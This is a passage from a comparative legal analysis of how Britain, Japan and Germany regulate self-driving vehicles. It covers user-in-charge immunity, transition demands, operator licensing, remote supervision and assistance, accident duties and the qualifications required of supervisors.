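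The principles do not cover the moment when a vehicle hands control back to a human. The department left that to the authorisation rules, and left problems during driverless journeys largely to operator licensing.

### Who counts as a user-in-charge

Suppose a commuter joins a motorway and switches on an authorised user-in-charge feature. She changes from driver to user-in-charge, because the feature is engaged and she is in the vehicle and in a position to control it, but is not controlling it.

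For most purposes the law still treats the user-in-charge as the driver. She needs the right licence, must not be disqualified and must be under the limits for alcohol and drugs. In its call for evidence, the Department for Transport added that she must be awake and stay in the driving seat. She does not have to watch the road and can watch something on the car's built-in screen, which will switch off if she needs to take over, but she cannot use her mobile phone. The department asked whether to relax any of the existing bans, and whether users-in-charge need special training. Ministers can use regulations to change how older traffic laws apply to users-in-charge.

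A user-in-charge who climbs into the back keeps these duties until somebody else becomes the user-in-charge or takes control, or the feature switches off. The law is less clear about a user-in-charge who falls asleep, because the Act's definition does not mention sleep. A court might hold that a sleeping person is not in a position to control the car. That person would then not be a user-in-charge and could not claim the role's immunity.

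### What the immunity covers

A user-in-charge is not guilty of offences that arise from the way the vehicle drives, such as speeding, going through a red light, failing to signal or driving without lights.

The immunity can also extend past the handover. If the car gives back control when a collision is already unavoidable, the user-in-charge is still protected unless their driving after the handover fell below the standard of a careful and competent driver and contributed to the offence.

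The British provisions on the user-in-charge do not require her to take over if she looks up from her screen and sees the car heading for floodwater, but no warning sounds. On their wording, she keeps her immunity even if she does nothing. A German Level 3 driver, by contrast, must take over when obvious circumstances call for it. The British rule follows from the self-driving test, which a vehicle cannot pass if it needs somebody to watch the road and step in. It is uncomfortable that the rule also excuses a person who saw the water, but it makes her legal position clear.

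The Act excludes four situations from the immunity:

- **Parking.** She cannot blame the car for stopping on double yellow lines if she then chooses to get out and walk away.
- **Tolls and charges.** If the car drives into London's congestion charging zone, somebody has to pay, and she can be liable if nobody does.
- **Tampering.** She loses the immunity if she deliberately interferes with the equipment so that the feature works outside its authorised limits. She also loses it if she knows that someone else has done so.
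- **An expired transition demand.** The immunity normally ends when the time for taking control runs out.

The immunity never covers drink-driving, because that offence concerns the driver's condition and not the way the car moves. For the purposes of the immunity, the Act treats dangerous driving as an offence arising from the manner of driving, so a user-in-charge might have escaped liability for setting off with a badly secured roof load. Parliament therefore created a new offence, which applies if it would have been obvious to a competent and careful user, when the feature was switched on, that the vehicle's state made it dangerous to use in that way.

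In court, the commuter would have to prove that she was the user-in-charge at the relevant time and, normally, that no transition period had expired. Her memory may not help much if she was watching a film, so the vehicle's records matter. Under the UN guidelines described in the call for evidence, vehicles would probably record when they start and stop driving themselves and when a human brakes, accelerates or steers. The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, whose four-year review led to the Act, also wanted vehicles to store the time and place of each transition demand. They proposed this for insurance claims, but the same record could settle a prosecution.

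People who rely on an authorisation that has changed have some protection. If the Secretary of State suspends an authorisation overnight and a commuter could not reasonably have known, the law treats her as if the suspension had not happened.

### When the car asks her to take over

Suppose the commuter's car meets roadworks that its software cannot handle and issues a transition demand, giving her a set time to take control. Under the Act, ministers must set requirements designed to ensure, as far as is reasonably practicable, that anyone who might legally be the user-in-charge can perceive the demand, including people with disabilities. A chime alone, for example, would not alert a deaf user. Only a demand that meets the requirements can end the user's immunity, so she should not lose it because the manufacturer chose a poor warning.

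The car must keep driving itself safely and legally while the user-in-charge puts down her book and works out what is happening. She keeps her immunity during this period as long as the car is still driving. If she takes the wheel early, she becomes the driver. If she does not, the car must alert her again when the time is up, and her immunity ends then.

The Act does not set the length of the period. The usual benchmark is ten seconds, the minimum in UN Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping. At 70 mph a car covers about 310 metres in that time, so it has to detect a problem well in advance or be able to handle it while waiting. The draft of the newer UN regulation that the department described sets no minimum and leaves manufacturers to justify their own figure. The department asked whether Britain should set one, and whether it should vary with the situation or the user. Ten seconds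 may be generous for someone glancing at a map and too short for someone absorbed in work, though a single figure would be easier to learn. The department also asked for evidence on how quickly people recover their awareness of the road.

If nobody responds, the vehicle must deal with the situation safely, which under Regulation 157 means performing a minimal-risk manoeuvre to bring itself to a safe stop. Suppose the commuter has fainted, and the car swerves onto the verge and hits a sign. She keeps her immunity if the swerve breached the requirement to deal safely with her failure to respond. She must produce enough evidence to raise the issue, and the prosecution must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt.

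If a user-in-charge fails to take over and the car stops as it should, she loses her immunity but is not automatically guilty of an offence. The Act does not attribute the vehicle's behaviour to a user-in-charge who did not cause it. A prosecutor would presumably have to base the case on her failure to take control, which may be difficult if she was unconscious. The department said more bluntly that the user becomes responsible for the vehicle's driving after the transition period, including the consequences of not taking over.

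### Journeys without a user-in-charge

A driverless shuttle cannot rely on a passenger to take over driving, because its passengers may be children or have no driving licence, and there may be no steering wheel. The Act makes it an offence to use a vehicle on the road with nobody in a position to control it, unless an authorised no-user-in-charge feature is engaged and a licensed operator oversees the journey.

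The Act contains little detail about what overseeing a journey involves. Section 12 allows, but does not require, ministers to set up an operator licensing scheme through regulations. They can require operators to hold a licence, attach conditions to it, and impose requirements on the journeys and the vehicles. If ministers use this power, they must aim to ensure that the operator has general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems during the journey, and that it is reputable, financially sound and competent. The Act defines an operator as "overseeing" a journey if regulations impose requirements on the operator for that journey, so what oversight involves depends entirely on regulations that ministers have yet to make.

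The Act itself does not require anyone to deactivate a vehicle remotely or approve its manoeuvres, or to have the power to do either. Ministers could introduce both duties under section 12, but need not.

A British operator's job could still be wider than that of a German technical supervisor. German law mainly requires the supervisor to react to the vehicle's signals, and leaves it unclear what happens when there is no signal. The British objective covers detecting problems as well as responding to them. If a shuttle mistakes floodwater for wet road and sends no alert, its operator could not easily argue that detection was someone else's responsibility. How far the operator has to go will depend on the regulations. The responsibility falls on the company, so no individual takes on the statutory duties that a German supervisor has.

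The two companies' responsibilities will overlap in this case. The self-driving entity is responsible for faults in the driving, which include misreading the water. Misreading the water is also a problem during a journey, and the department listed the driving system's limits among the problems operators might face. One company can hold both roles, and the department has promised an integrated scheme for companies that do. Where the roles are held by separate companies, the regulations or a contract will have to specify who must report such problems to whom, and how quickly.

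In their joint report of January 2022, the Law Commissions proposed a licensed operator for these journeys and recommended a published safety standard. The standard would inform operator licensing, authorisation and the regulation of vehicles already in use. The department is still drawing on that report, so it limited its call for evidence to gaps in it.

### What the government asked about licensing

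In its call for evidence, which ran from 4 December 2025 to 5 March 2026, the Department for Transport took the view that an operator would have to monitor the status of its vehicles and journeys. This could mean knowing where each vehicle is, where it is going, and who or what is on board. It does not mean watching the road ahead in order to brake, because a vehicle that relied on such monitoring would not meet the self-driving test.

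The department expected operators' needs to differ. A company might have to send out a support vehicle, talk to a stranded passenger or explain to a police officer how to move a van. The department asked which capabilities every operator should have, and how operators should prevent and respond to crimes on board, such as sexual assault. It also asked which existing rules for lorry operators should apply to driverless lorries, and how many vehicles one remote assistant should support.

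A private car can have a no-user-in-charge feature too, so its owner may need an operator. The department suggested that the operator might handle breakdowns while the owner remained responsible for keeping the car roadworthy. Operators may also want to contract out maintenance or their whole control room, as German keepers can. The licence holder would keep ultimate legal responsibility for overseeing the journey, and the department asked what conditions to place on such contracts.

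Much of the rest concerned remote assistance, in which a person in an operations centre helps the driving system. This is the closest British equivalent of manoeuvre approval. If a broken-down lorry blocked a British road, as in the German example, and a driverless shuttle stopped behind it, a remote assistant could tell the shuttle that the lorry was not about to move, or suggest a path round it. The driving system would then determine whether the shuttle moved.

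The department wanted the system to keep final responsibility for the driving, and said assistance should not be safety critical. The reasons are legal as well as practical, since a shuttle that depended on someone being ready to intervene immediately could not pass the self-driving test.

Unlike the German supervisor, the assistant has no statutory duty to approve a safe manoeuvre. If the shuttle does something that would be an offence for a human driver, it commits a traffic infraction under the Act, even if the assistant advised or agreed to it.

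The department asked how often operators should be able to use remote assistance. Frequency matters because a vehicle that needs advice at every junction, rather than once a week for an unusual problem, probably should not have passed the test. The department also asked about assistants' training, health checks, qualifications and working hours.

### Remote driving

Since a no-user-in-charge journey can include a stretch driven remotely, the department suggested using operator licensing for remote driving that supports a no-user-in-charge feature. It set out three possible uses:

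1. **Recovery.** The driving system develops a fault, and a remote driver moves the vehicle slowly to the side of the road to wait for collection.
2. **Getting past a problem.** The system cannot cope even with advice, so a remote driver takes over briefly, perhaps with passengers on board.
3. **Routine stretches.** A lorry drives itself on motorways and main roads, and a remote driver takes it along the smaller roads to and from the depot.

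The first use is the easiest to justify, because without it the vehicle would stand in traffic until somebody arrived. In the third, remote driving is a routine part of the service, used when nothing has gone wrong. The department saw risks in all of them, including cyber attacks, poor or delayed connections, and drivers who do not know enough about what is happening around the vehicle. It asked when to allow each use and how to assess the equipment, because the usual vehicle approval process may not cover controls located outside the vehicle. Remote drivers would need at least a valid licence for the type of vehicle.

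Remote driving of an ordinary car would fall outside this scheme. A company that remotely drives hire cars to customers' doors, with no automated feature involved, would not be running a no-user-in-charge journey, so it would not need an operator's licence under the Act. The new offence of using a vehicle without a driver does not seem to apply either, because it covers only cases where no individual is controlling the vehicle or in a position to do so, and the provision does not require that individual to be on board. The Law Commission of England and Wales gave the government separate advice on remote driving in 2023. The 2024 Act has nothing comparable to Germany's regulation on remote driving.

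### The interim route for pilots and passenger services

Companies can run vehicles without a safety driver, a person ready to take control during a trial, before 2027. The Department for Transport's *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026), guidance published on 31 March, combines older powers with Part 5 of the 2024 Act. A pilot needs a vehicle special order, which exempts the vehicle from rules it cannot meet, such as a 1986 regulation against leaving a motor vehicle unattended. The vehicle must also be listed as self-driving under a 2018 Act. A service that carries passengers is also expected to have a permit under Part 5.

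Part 5 came into force on 15 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026 enter into force* (2026). A permit exempts the service from taxi, private hire and bus law, which assumes a human driver. It specifies the area, vehicles, period and any conditions. The Department for Transport's *Automated Passenger Services permitting scheme Government Response* (2026) explained that permits can last up to five years, but that the first ones will run for about 12 to 18 months. Just over half of those who answered the consultation question supported the five-year maximum. Many opponents wanted a limit of a year or less because the technology is changing quickly.

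Part 5 does not itself lay down rules on remote supervision. The expectations are in the department's guidance, and become binding through the conditions of each order or permit. They fall into two groups, because the special order deals mainly with the vehicle and its operation, and the permit with the passengers:

| Subject | Vehicle special order | Passenger service permit |
|---|---|---|
| Problems on the road | The operator detects and responds to faults in the driving system and the vehicle | The holder plans for what happens to passengers if the service fails |
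| Help for the driving system | Advice only, with proven communications and a fallback | Details of any outside firm that runs the operations centre |
| People on board | The operator detects and responds to problems with passengers or loads | Passengers can get remote support, and the holder monitors the cabin by CCTV or other means |
| Remote staff | Training, working hours and checks in proportion to the risk of the role | Background checks for staff who may deal with vulnerable people |

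The rule limiting remote assistance to advice is the firmest Britain has on the subject so far. Officials check compliance on paper and through practical assessment, including the delay, bandwidth and coverage of the connection. The guidance does not set out a general right to drive pilot vehicles remotely, and a vehicle must be able to perform the whole driving task without anybody controlling or monitoring it. But the department foresaw that some staff might be able to control vehicle functions or override safety systems, and it may ask for more vetting if a role gives one person that much influence.

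The guidance does not expressly require a remote stop button, and the published requirements do not spell out a duty like the German one. The closest provision is the operator's incident management plan, which should explain how the emergency services can enter, secure and immobilise the vehicle, and how a damaged vehicle can be moved in an emergency. A firefighter at the scene must therefore have a way to immobilise the vehicle, and an operator may well choose to provide one from the control room.

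A taxi-like service also needs the consent of every taxi and private hire licensing authority in whose area it would run, and a bus-like service needs consent where a public body controls the bus network through franchising. An authority has six weeks to answer a written request. If it gives no answer, or refuses without written reasons, the law treats it as having consented. The government must also consult the emergency services and traffic authorities, but they have no veto. For taxi-like services in Scotland and Wales, the devolved governments grant the permits.

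In London, the consent comes from Transport for London (TfL), the city's transport authority. When the London Assembly Transport Committee published *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) in October, TfL had promised guidance on how it will decide but had given no date for it. The committee wanted the power to license these services transferred to TfL. It had also heard no convincing plans for protecting a passenger who is assaulted, coerced or taken ill. A driver would notice many of these emergencies. A camera and a call button may not be enough if the passenger cannot press the button and nobody is watching the video. The permit guidance does not require anyone to watch it continuously.

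### What has to happen before late 2027

Parliament has yet to approve the safety principles. The authorisation regulations must then turn the general aims for transition demands into requirements that a manufacturer can test. The licensing regulations must specify what an operator has to be able to do. The government planned a further consultation for late 2026, and the department has said it will consult on the details of authorisation. By October no driverless passenger service had started in London, although several companies were testing there and hoped to launch before the end of the year.

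The government aims to bring the rest of the Act into force in the second half of 2027, and the department's pilot guidance narrows this to late 2027. The UN regulation on automated driving, with which the government wants to align its rules, should come into force in early 2027, leaving only months to fit the British requirements to it. The first pilots may help, since the government introduced permits early partly to learn from them. But an 18-month permit granted in summer 2026 would run until about the end of 2027, so ministers will probably have to write the operator's duties before the first full set of results is available.

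## How Japanese supervisors monitor vehicles and respond to accidents

Japan has already put into law much of what Britain still has to decide. Its Road Traffic Act sets out what the supervisor of a driverless service must do when the vehicle stops on a level crossing, when an ambulance needs to get past it and when it injures somebody. Before the first journey, the police check that the operator has the people and equipment to carry out these duties. Nearly all of the supervisor's duties begin only once the vehicle has stopped.

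The relevant provisions are Articles 75-12 to 75-29. Kagoshima Prefectural Police's *特定自動運行に係る許可制度に関する解釈及び運用上の留意事項について* (2023), an internal circular, interprets them one by one. The National Police Agency's *特定自動運行許可に係る申請書等の記載要領* (2024) is the corresponding guide for applicants.

### One approval for the vehicle and one for the operation

A service needs approval for the vehicle's automated system under the Road Transport Vehicle Act. IATSS's *自動車の安全運転を確保するための法体系*, a chapter on Japanese road safety law, explains that the system must replace all of a driver's perception, prediction, judgement and control when it runs under conditions set by the transport minister, such as place, weather and speed. City-Yuwa Partners' *Autonomous Vehicles*, a law firm's overview, dates the first safety standards for Level 4 systems to January 2023. Large over-the-air software updates also need permission.

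The Road Traffic Act also requires the system to be able to stop the vehicle immediately, automatically and safely if the vehicle becomes defective or leaves its permitted conditions.

The operator applies to the prefectural public safety commission, which supervises the prefecture's police, for a permit to run the service. A route that crosses a prefectural boundary needs a permit from each commission. The application contains an operation plan, which the police want to be specific. The operator should draw the route on a map and supply a timetable, because "daytime" is too vague. Weather limits should be specific too, such as "no rain or fog so heavy that the vehicle cannot detect the traffic around it" rather than "no bad weather".

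Ikeuchi, in *Initiatives for Realization of Automated Driving by Japan Police*, a National Police Agency presentation, summarises the five criteria for a permit:

1. The vehicle is capable of specified automated operation.
2. The operation will stay within the conditions set for the automated system.
3. The operator and its staff can be expected to carry out their legal duties smoothly and reliably.
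4. The operation is unlikely to interfere significantly with other traffic.
5. The operation carries people or goods and makes life more convenient for local residents or improves their welfare.

The commission must consult the transport minister on the first two, which links the two approvals. For example, if the minister's conditions require a magnetic guide cable under the road, the plan cannot include a street without one. Fog that nobody could foresee does not count against the plan.

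The fourth criterion rules out a service whose vehicles keep making emergency stops, stand still for long periods or drive slowly on a busy road. The fifth criterion exists because some disruption is acceptable. According to Kagoshima Prefectural Police, residents who put up with the disruption should get something in return, such as a bus where there was none. The commission has to ask the mayor whether residents will benefit, but it can grant the permit even if the mayor objects. A private car that carries only its owner seems unlikely to meet the fifth criterion.

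The permit has no expiry date, but the operator needs fresh permission to change the route or the number of vehicles. The commission publishes the route and hours, partly so that other motorists can choose a different road. The economy ministry (METI, 2023) dates the first permit, for vehicles in the town of Eiheiji, to 11 May 2023.

### The operator, the supervisor and the on-site staff

The operator holds the permit, trains everyone who works on the service and appoints the supervisor. It can choose supervisors from a rota or use another company's employees. In either case, the police require the operator, as a condition of the permit, to record who was on duty and when.

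Under Article 75-20, the operator may place the supervisor at a centre rather than in the vehicle. If it does, it must install remote monitoring equipment at the centre and appoint on-site staff whom the supervisor can send to an accident. The law sets no qualifications for these staff, but examiners check that they will be able to do the work.

The choice changes several of the supervisor's duties:

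| Situation | Supervisor at a centre | Supervisor in the vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Accident | Alerts the fire service, sends on-site staff and reports to the police | Helps the injured, prevents further danger and reports to the police |
| Vehicle stuck on a level crossing | Telephones the railway company | Uses a flare or other emergency signal |
| Vehicle stuck on a motorway | Switches on a warning sign fixed to the back of the vehicle | Puts out a portable warning sign |

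A sign that works from the centre avoids the difficulty that German remote drivers have with warning triangles.

During the journey, the vehicle must also display the words "automated operation in progress" at the front and back. The display must change with the state of the system, so a sticker is not enough.

Bus, taxi and freight companies have additional duties under transport business law. The transport ministry made rules for them in 2023 that aim to keep driverless transport as safe as conventional transport, according to its outline, MLIT's *道路運送法施行規則等の一部を改正する省令等について* (2023). One of a carrier's ordinary duties is to hold a roll call with its drivers, normally face to face. The June 2026 version of a notice on alternatives to meeting in person, MLIT's *対面による点呼と同等の効果を有するものとして国土交通大臣が定める方法を定める告示* (2026), applies to both drivers and "specified automated operation safety staff". Carriers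 therefore have to treat these staff much like drivers for roll calls, even though the Road Traffic Act does not. A ministry working group's agenda in MLIT's *自動運転ワーキンググループ 中間とりまとめ* (2025) also included how a carrier should manage a driverless operation and how it can entrust that management to someone else.

### Watching the equipment

Under Article 75-21(1), a supervisor at a centre must monitor whether the remote monitoring equipment is working and end the operation immediately if it is not. The article does not require the supervisor to watch the road.

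The monitoring equipment must constantly receive, in real time, clear images of the road and traffic in all directions, images and sound from inside the vehicle, and the vehicle's position. The supervisor must also be able to talk to people inside and outside the vehicle. The rule does not require the equipment to display the images constantly, as Kagoshima Prefectural Police point out. A supervisor can therefore have a different vehicle on the screen, or none at all.

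The equipment must alert the supervisor as soon as reception fails, which includes a serious delay or a picture too poor to work with. The applicant must state how much delay will trigger the alert, and examiners decide whether that is reasonable. They also check that the supervisor can easily reach a control for ending the operation.

The equipment at the centre has to record what it receives, including conversations and alerts. A recording from the vehicle's own cameras would not meet this requirement, because the police want to know afterwards what the supervisor could see and hear. If the picture froze ten seconds before a collision, the centre's recording should show it. The law does not specify how long the operator must keep these recordings, so the police set a period through guidance or a permit condition.

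The duty to end the operation is hard to fulfil when the connection fails, since the stop command may have to travel over the same link. German law requires the vehicle to stop itself when it loses contact. The Japanese article places the duty on the supervisor, and examiners ask whether the supervisor can end the operation at once. To satisfy them, an operator presumably needs either a second communication channel or a vehicle that stops when the first one fails.

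The Cabinet Office's *地域活性化・人手不足対応ワーキング・グループ（第10回）議事録* (2026), the minutes of a deregulation working group's May 2026 meeting, reports that one member, Ochiai, had heard from several people who did not know what counted as a constant connection where reception is poor. In June, the communications ministry issued recommendations on infrastructure for commercial services, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications published report on communications infrastructure requirements* (2026). Better coverage would reduce the problem, but an operator planning a route through a mountain tunnel still needs to know how long a gap the police will accept.

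### Why the supervisor does not have to watch the road

The supervisor's duty during the journey is light because of how the Act defines specified automated operation. An operation does not qualify if somebody operates the vehicle's controls in response to the road, the traffic and the state of the vehicle. That person is legally driving, whether they are in the vehicle or in an office. They are also legally driving if this is their assigned role but the system performs so well that they never touch the controls.

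Under the police's interpretation, a supervisor would probably become a driver if the operator, as an extra precaution, told them to watch the road ahead throughout the journey and brake if the shuttle missed a pedestrian. The service would then no longer be a specified automated operation. This prevents an operator from using a tired person in front of a screen to make up for a system that is not good enough to run alone. The British self-driving test has a similar effect.

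Having a control that ends the operation cannot by itself make the supervisor a driver, because the Act requires the supervisor to use that control when monitoring fails. But the police's list of supervisor duties does not include ending an operation because of danger on the road. A Japanese supervisor who happens to see a shuttle heading for a flooded underpass therefore has no clearer instructions than a German supervisor would.

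### After the vehicle stops

When the operation ends on a road, Article 75-21(2) requires the supervisor to check whether anything calls for action. The police expect the supervisor to find out:

- whether a police officer is giving orders to the vehicle or the supervisor
- whether an ambulance, fire engine or other emergency vehicle is nearby or approaching
- whether the vehicle is standing where it may not park
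- whether there has been an accident
- whether the vehicle is on a level crossing
- whether it is in a motorway lane or on the shoulder beside one.

Article 75-22 covers the first three. If an officer has closed the street, the supervisor must make the vehicle move as the officer directs. The supervisor may have to send somebody from a nearby base to drive it, so examiners look at where these people wait, how many there are and whether they have a manual. The duty towards emergency vehicles works in the same way, although an ambulance crew may not be able to wait long for a driver.

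These duties apply only once the operation has ended. If a shuttle is still moving when an ambulance comes up behind it, the supervisor has no duty under the article, and the system must either make way correctly or stop. Kagoshima Prefectural Police acknowledge that automated systems have difficulty handling police directions and emergency vehicles on their own, so at first vehicles will probably often stop and need human help.

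Parking is a more ordinary problem. A sudden downpour may force a vehicle to stop in front of a fire hydrant or on a bend, and the supervisor must immediately arrange to reposition it or take it elsewhere. This duty matters all the more because the usual charge for abandoned vehicles applies only when a driver has left the vehicle, so it does not cover driverless ones.

The last two checks lead to duties under Article 75-24. A vehicle stuck on a level crossing or a motorway is dangerous within minutes, so the supervisor must give warning and arrange to move it. On a crossing, the supervisor may have staff push it off by hand or call a tow truck. The duties do not apply if someone can drive the vehicle immediately, for instance a supervisor on board with the right licence.

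### An accident from alarm to arrival

Suppose a shuttle carrying three passengers turns at a junction and knocks a cyclist down. The supervisor is at a centre several kilometres away, watching another vehicle.

The supervisor first has to learn of the collision. The equipment rules require an alarm for a lost or degraded signal but do not mention one for a crash. The operator therefore has to cover crash alerts in its plan, which must describe the equipment and procedures for responding to accidents. A sensible operator would have the shuttle raise an alarm whenever it stops unexpectedly. The supervisor can then view the shuttle's cameras and speak to the passengers and anybody outside.

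After an accident, Article 75-23(1) requires the supervisor to notify the nearest fire service, which also runs the ambulances in Japan, and to send on-site staff to the scene. The supervisor must also tell the police when and where the accident happened, how many people are dead or injured, how serious the injuries are, what is damaged, what the vehicles were carrying and what has been done so far. Unlike a driver at the scene, who could examine an injured cyclist directly, the supervisor has to rely on cameras and what bystanders say, so examiners check whether the operator can gather this information accurately.

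The on-site staff set off from their base. The law sets no time limit for the journey, but examiners work out how long it takes to reach any point on the route and judge whether that is reasonable. They are particularly concerned about busy roads, where wreckage could block traffic or cause another crash.

On arrival, the staff must prevent further danger on the road, for example by moving the shuttle, the bicycle and any debris to a safe place. Article 75-23 does not require them to help the injured. A supervisor travelling in the shuttle would have had that duty, as an ordinary driver does. When the supervisor is remote, the law relies on the call to the fire service instead. This is probably realistic, because an ambulance will often arrive before the operator's staff, but until then the cyclist depends on whoever is nearby. The commission can reduce this gap by requiring, as a permit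 condition, that the operator ask people in the vehicle to help. That condition does little if the only passenger is a child or the vehicle carries only parcels.

After an accident, the police advise operators to keep the shuttle out of service until the cause has been established and steps have been taken to prevent a recurrence. They can make this a permit condition. Finding the cause may take time. In July 2026 the government still listed an accident investigation system among the things it had to build, according to the Digital Agency's *モビリティ･ロードマップ2026の概要* (2026), which summarises its transport plan.

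### No power to approve manoeuvres

In Japan, the supervisor can watch the vehicle, end the operation and respond to what happens afterwards, but the law does not give them the power to approve manoeuvres, as German law does. The duties in the police guidance do not include assessing a route the vehicle has proposed or suggesting another one.

The law does not expressly forbid manoeuvre approval either, and the police guidance does not settle whether it is allowed. An operator could argue that a supervisor who clicks "proceed" is not operating the steering or the brakes, because the vehicle still drives itself. But the supervisor would be making the decision in response to the road and the traffic, which is close to the Act's description of a driver. An operator planning to rely on such approvals would be wise to ask the commission first.

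A Japanese shuttle behind the broken-down lorry in the German example has fewer options. It can pass the lorry if its system can do so within the traffic rules. Otherwise it waits, or the operation ends and somebody drives it past. Repeated long waits are a problem for the operator because they can raise doubts about whether the fourth permit criterion is met.

Because no supervisor can approve exceptions, developers need to know exactly what the traffic rules allow before they write the software. The police told the Cabinet Office's working group that automated vehicles must obey the same rules as everyone else, and the transport ministry said the same in its safety guideline of September 2025. In October 2025 the National Police Agency therefore opened a forum where developers can ask how a rule applies at a particular place. By May 2026 developers had submitted about 80 cases.

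In one case, a developer wanted its vehicle to drive over a striped area painted on the road when the queue for a right-turn lane was too long. The police replied that the stripes guide traffic but that the Road Traffic Act does not prohibit driving on them, so the developer could program the vehicle to do it. That answer applies to every later journey, whereas in Germany a supervisor might have had to consider a question like this while passengers waited.

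Tier IV, a Japanese developer of self-driving software, described a harder case at a junction near Shiojiri station, where cars turn left and then almost immediately right. The law requires a vehicle turning left to keep to the left edge of the road, so Tier IV's vehicle has to change lanes twice in a short distance. Local drivers turn directly into the second lane. Tier IV told the working group that obeying the rule strictly could confuse them and lead to accidents. It also asked how hard another car may have to brake when an automated vehicle changes lanes in heavy traffic, because the law forbids causing a "sudden" change of speed but sets no numerical limit.

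A supervisor with German powers would not solve the Shiojiri problem, which arises on every trip. The police would have to interpret the rule more flexibly, or the operator would have to change the route. The German procedure still has an advantage when a lorry breaks down once on an otherwise suitable street, since no forum can resolve such a case in advance.

The police plan to publish sample answers and share the rest with companies that ask. Members of the working group worried that prefectures might interpret the law differently. The National Police Agency replied that prefectural forces consult it when in doubt.

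### Remote driving and ISO 7856

Japanese law has treated the remote driver as a driver since the early trials. The transport ministry began to relax vehicle standards for tests with nobody on board in 2017, according to City-Yuwa Partners. The police published criteria for such tests in September 2019, according to slides from SIP-adus, a government research programme on automated driving. Remote control required police permission, but a company testing an ordinary automated car with a driver inside could usually proceed without it if it followed the police guidelines.

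In a permitted driverless service, remote driving can begin only after the automated operation has ended. The National Police Agency's guide gives the example of a supervisor remotely correcting the position of a badly parked vehicle. The operator must include remote driving in its plan, and examiners check that the centre has the right equipment. The operator may also need a separate road-use permit under Article 77, because the police believe remote driving can significantly affect other traffic.

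The supervisor legally becomes a driver while moving the shuttle two metres along the kerb by remote control, and is a supervisor again if it then resumes its route under its own control. According to City-Yuwa Partners, a supervisor does not generally need a driving licence, because supervising is not driving. A supervisor who is expected to take the remote controls does need a licence for that type of vehicle.

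The international standard ISO 7856, issued on 3 June 2025, deals with the technical side of this work. Japan led the drafting. METI's *New International Standard for Remote Support for Low-Speed Automated Driving Systems Issued* (2025) explains that it covers driverless vehicles that run on fixed routes at up to 32 km/h. It describes two kinds of support from a control centre:

- **Information.** When a vehicle stops or is about to restart, the operator at the centre provides information about people and vehicles around the stop.
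- **Remote driving.** If heavy rain or fog makes it unsafe for the vehicle to go on by itself, the operator moves it to a safe place or stops it.

ISO 7856 specifies how far the vehicle's cameras must see, how good the data and the connection must be, and how to test these. The Japanese permit rules are much less exact. They require images clear enough for the supervisor to carry out the legal duties, and leave the applicant to propose a limit for delays. A manufacturer that meets the standard therefore has useful evidence to show an examiner.

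The standard does not specify who may provide the support or who is responsible for it. In Japan, moving a shuttle out of the fog by remote control counts as driving, so the rules on licences and road use apply. It is less clear whether telling the shuttle that a passenger is still standing by the door also counts. This looks like help rather than control, but if the shuttle cannot leave until the operator gives the all-clear, the operator's decision affects when it moves. Approving a manoeuvre raises the same doubt.

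### A journey with no driver

Under Japanese law, the person behind the wheel of a Level 3 vehicle remains the driver while the system is on. For Level 4, the 2022 amendment excluded specified automated operation from the definition of driving, so lawmakers did not have to decide whether the operator, the supervisor or the manufacturer was the driver.

According to Kagoshima Prefectural Police, the scheme divides a driver's duties by whether an automated system can perform them. For those it can perform, such as keeping to the speed limit, the operator must use a system that meets the safety standards. For the others, such as reporting an accident, the Act requires an equivalent response from people, and the commission examines how the operator will provide it. Because every duty is assigned to either the system or people, the vehicle can legally operate without a driver. This practical approach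 probably helped Japan to legislate quickly.

It works less well for rules that mention only "the driver". The ban on unnecessary sudden braking, for example, applies to drivers and so does not cover a driverless bus, although the speed limit still does because it applies to vehicles. The police say that a bus that keeps braking sharply for no reason probably has a system that fails the safety standards, and that they can act against the operator on that ground. This is an indirect way to deal with bad driving, and it depends on showing that the system is defective.

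In April 2024, the administrative lawyer Harada described the wider problem to a government working group (Digital Agency, *The 5th Meeting of the Sub-Working Group on Social Rules*, 2024). Most of the Road Traffic Act consists of duties for drivers, backed by criminal penalties, and in a fully automated vehicle those duties apply to nobody. Harada suggested that the law could transfer them to the vehicle's user or to the manufacturer. It could, for example, refuse a roadworthiness inspection to a user who had not paid a charge. But a manufacturer is responsible for a great many vehicles, and Harada thought the threat of criminal punishment might discourage companies from developing automated ones.

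At the same meeting, Matsunaga, who lost his wife and daughter in a 2019 crash and represented bereaved families, rejected the idea that nobody is driving, arguing that people write the program, so "humans are driving the machine". He supported automated vehicles and expected them to save many lives, but he wanted their engineers to learn the traffic rules and to face punishment if they built a vehicle that could not follow them. His view is hard to turn into a definition of the driver, despite its moral appeal, because hundreds of engineers may have worked on the program, and none of them can put out a warning sign or call an ambulance when the bus breaks down.

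## Who may supervise, and how many vehicles at once

A bus driver with twenty years' experience but no engineering degree or technician's certificate cannot be a technical supervisor in Germany. In Japan, the same driver could supervise a driverless bus even after giving up their driving licence, as long as they were not expected to drive it. Britain has not yet decided who may do this work. None of the three countries sets a general limit on how many vehicles one person may supervise, although that number affects the cost of a service and how quickly a stranded vehicle gets help.

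### Germany's engineers and their helpers

Section 14 of the AFGBV, in the Bundesministerium der Justiz text, requires the technical supervisor to have:

- a degree or a state technician's certificate in mechanical, automotive, electrical, aerospace or aeronautical engineering
- training from the manufacturer of the vehicle in question
- a valid driving licence for that class of vehicle
- a record that shows the person to be reliable.

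Computer science is not on the list, so a programmer who helped write the driving software might not qualify as a supervisor. A newly qualified mechanical engineer could, because the ordinance does not require work experience. A master mechanic's certificate is enough for the person responsible for the vehicle's daily check, but not for the supervisor.

The manufacturer's training covers only that maker's vehicle, so a control centre running shuttles from two makers needs supervisors with both sets of training. To show reliability, a supervisor must provide a certificate of conduct and extracts from the official registers of drivers. Anyone with more than three penalty points for traffic offences is ineligible. If the keeper adds or replaces a supervisor, it must notify the authority immediately and send the same documents for the new person.

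The helpers a supervisor may use need three years' work experience in transport or the motor trade, but no degree. They also need training from the manufacturer at least once a year, which ends with a practical test that includes simulated malfunctions. Helpers need a driving licence only if they will drive the vehicle manually or approve manoeuvres, so a helper who only talks to passengers does not need one. The three-point limit in section 14 applies to the supervisor, and the provision does not repeat it for helpers.

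A German control room could therefore consist of one engineer and several former bus drivers who handle most of the requests. The ordinance does not specify how many helpers an engineer may have, or whether the engineer must be in the room while they work.

### Does a supervisor need to be an engineer?

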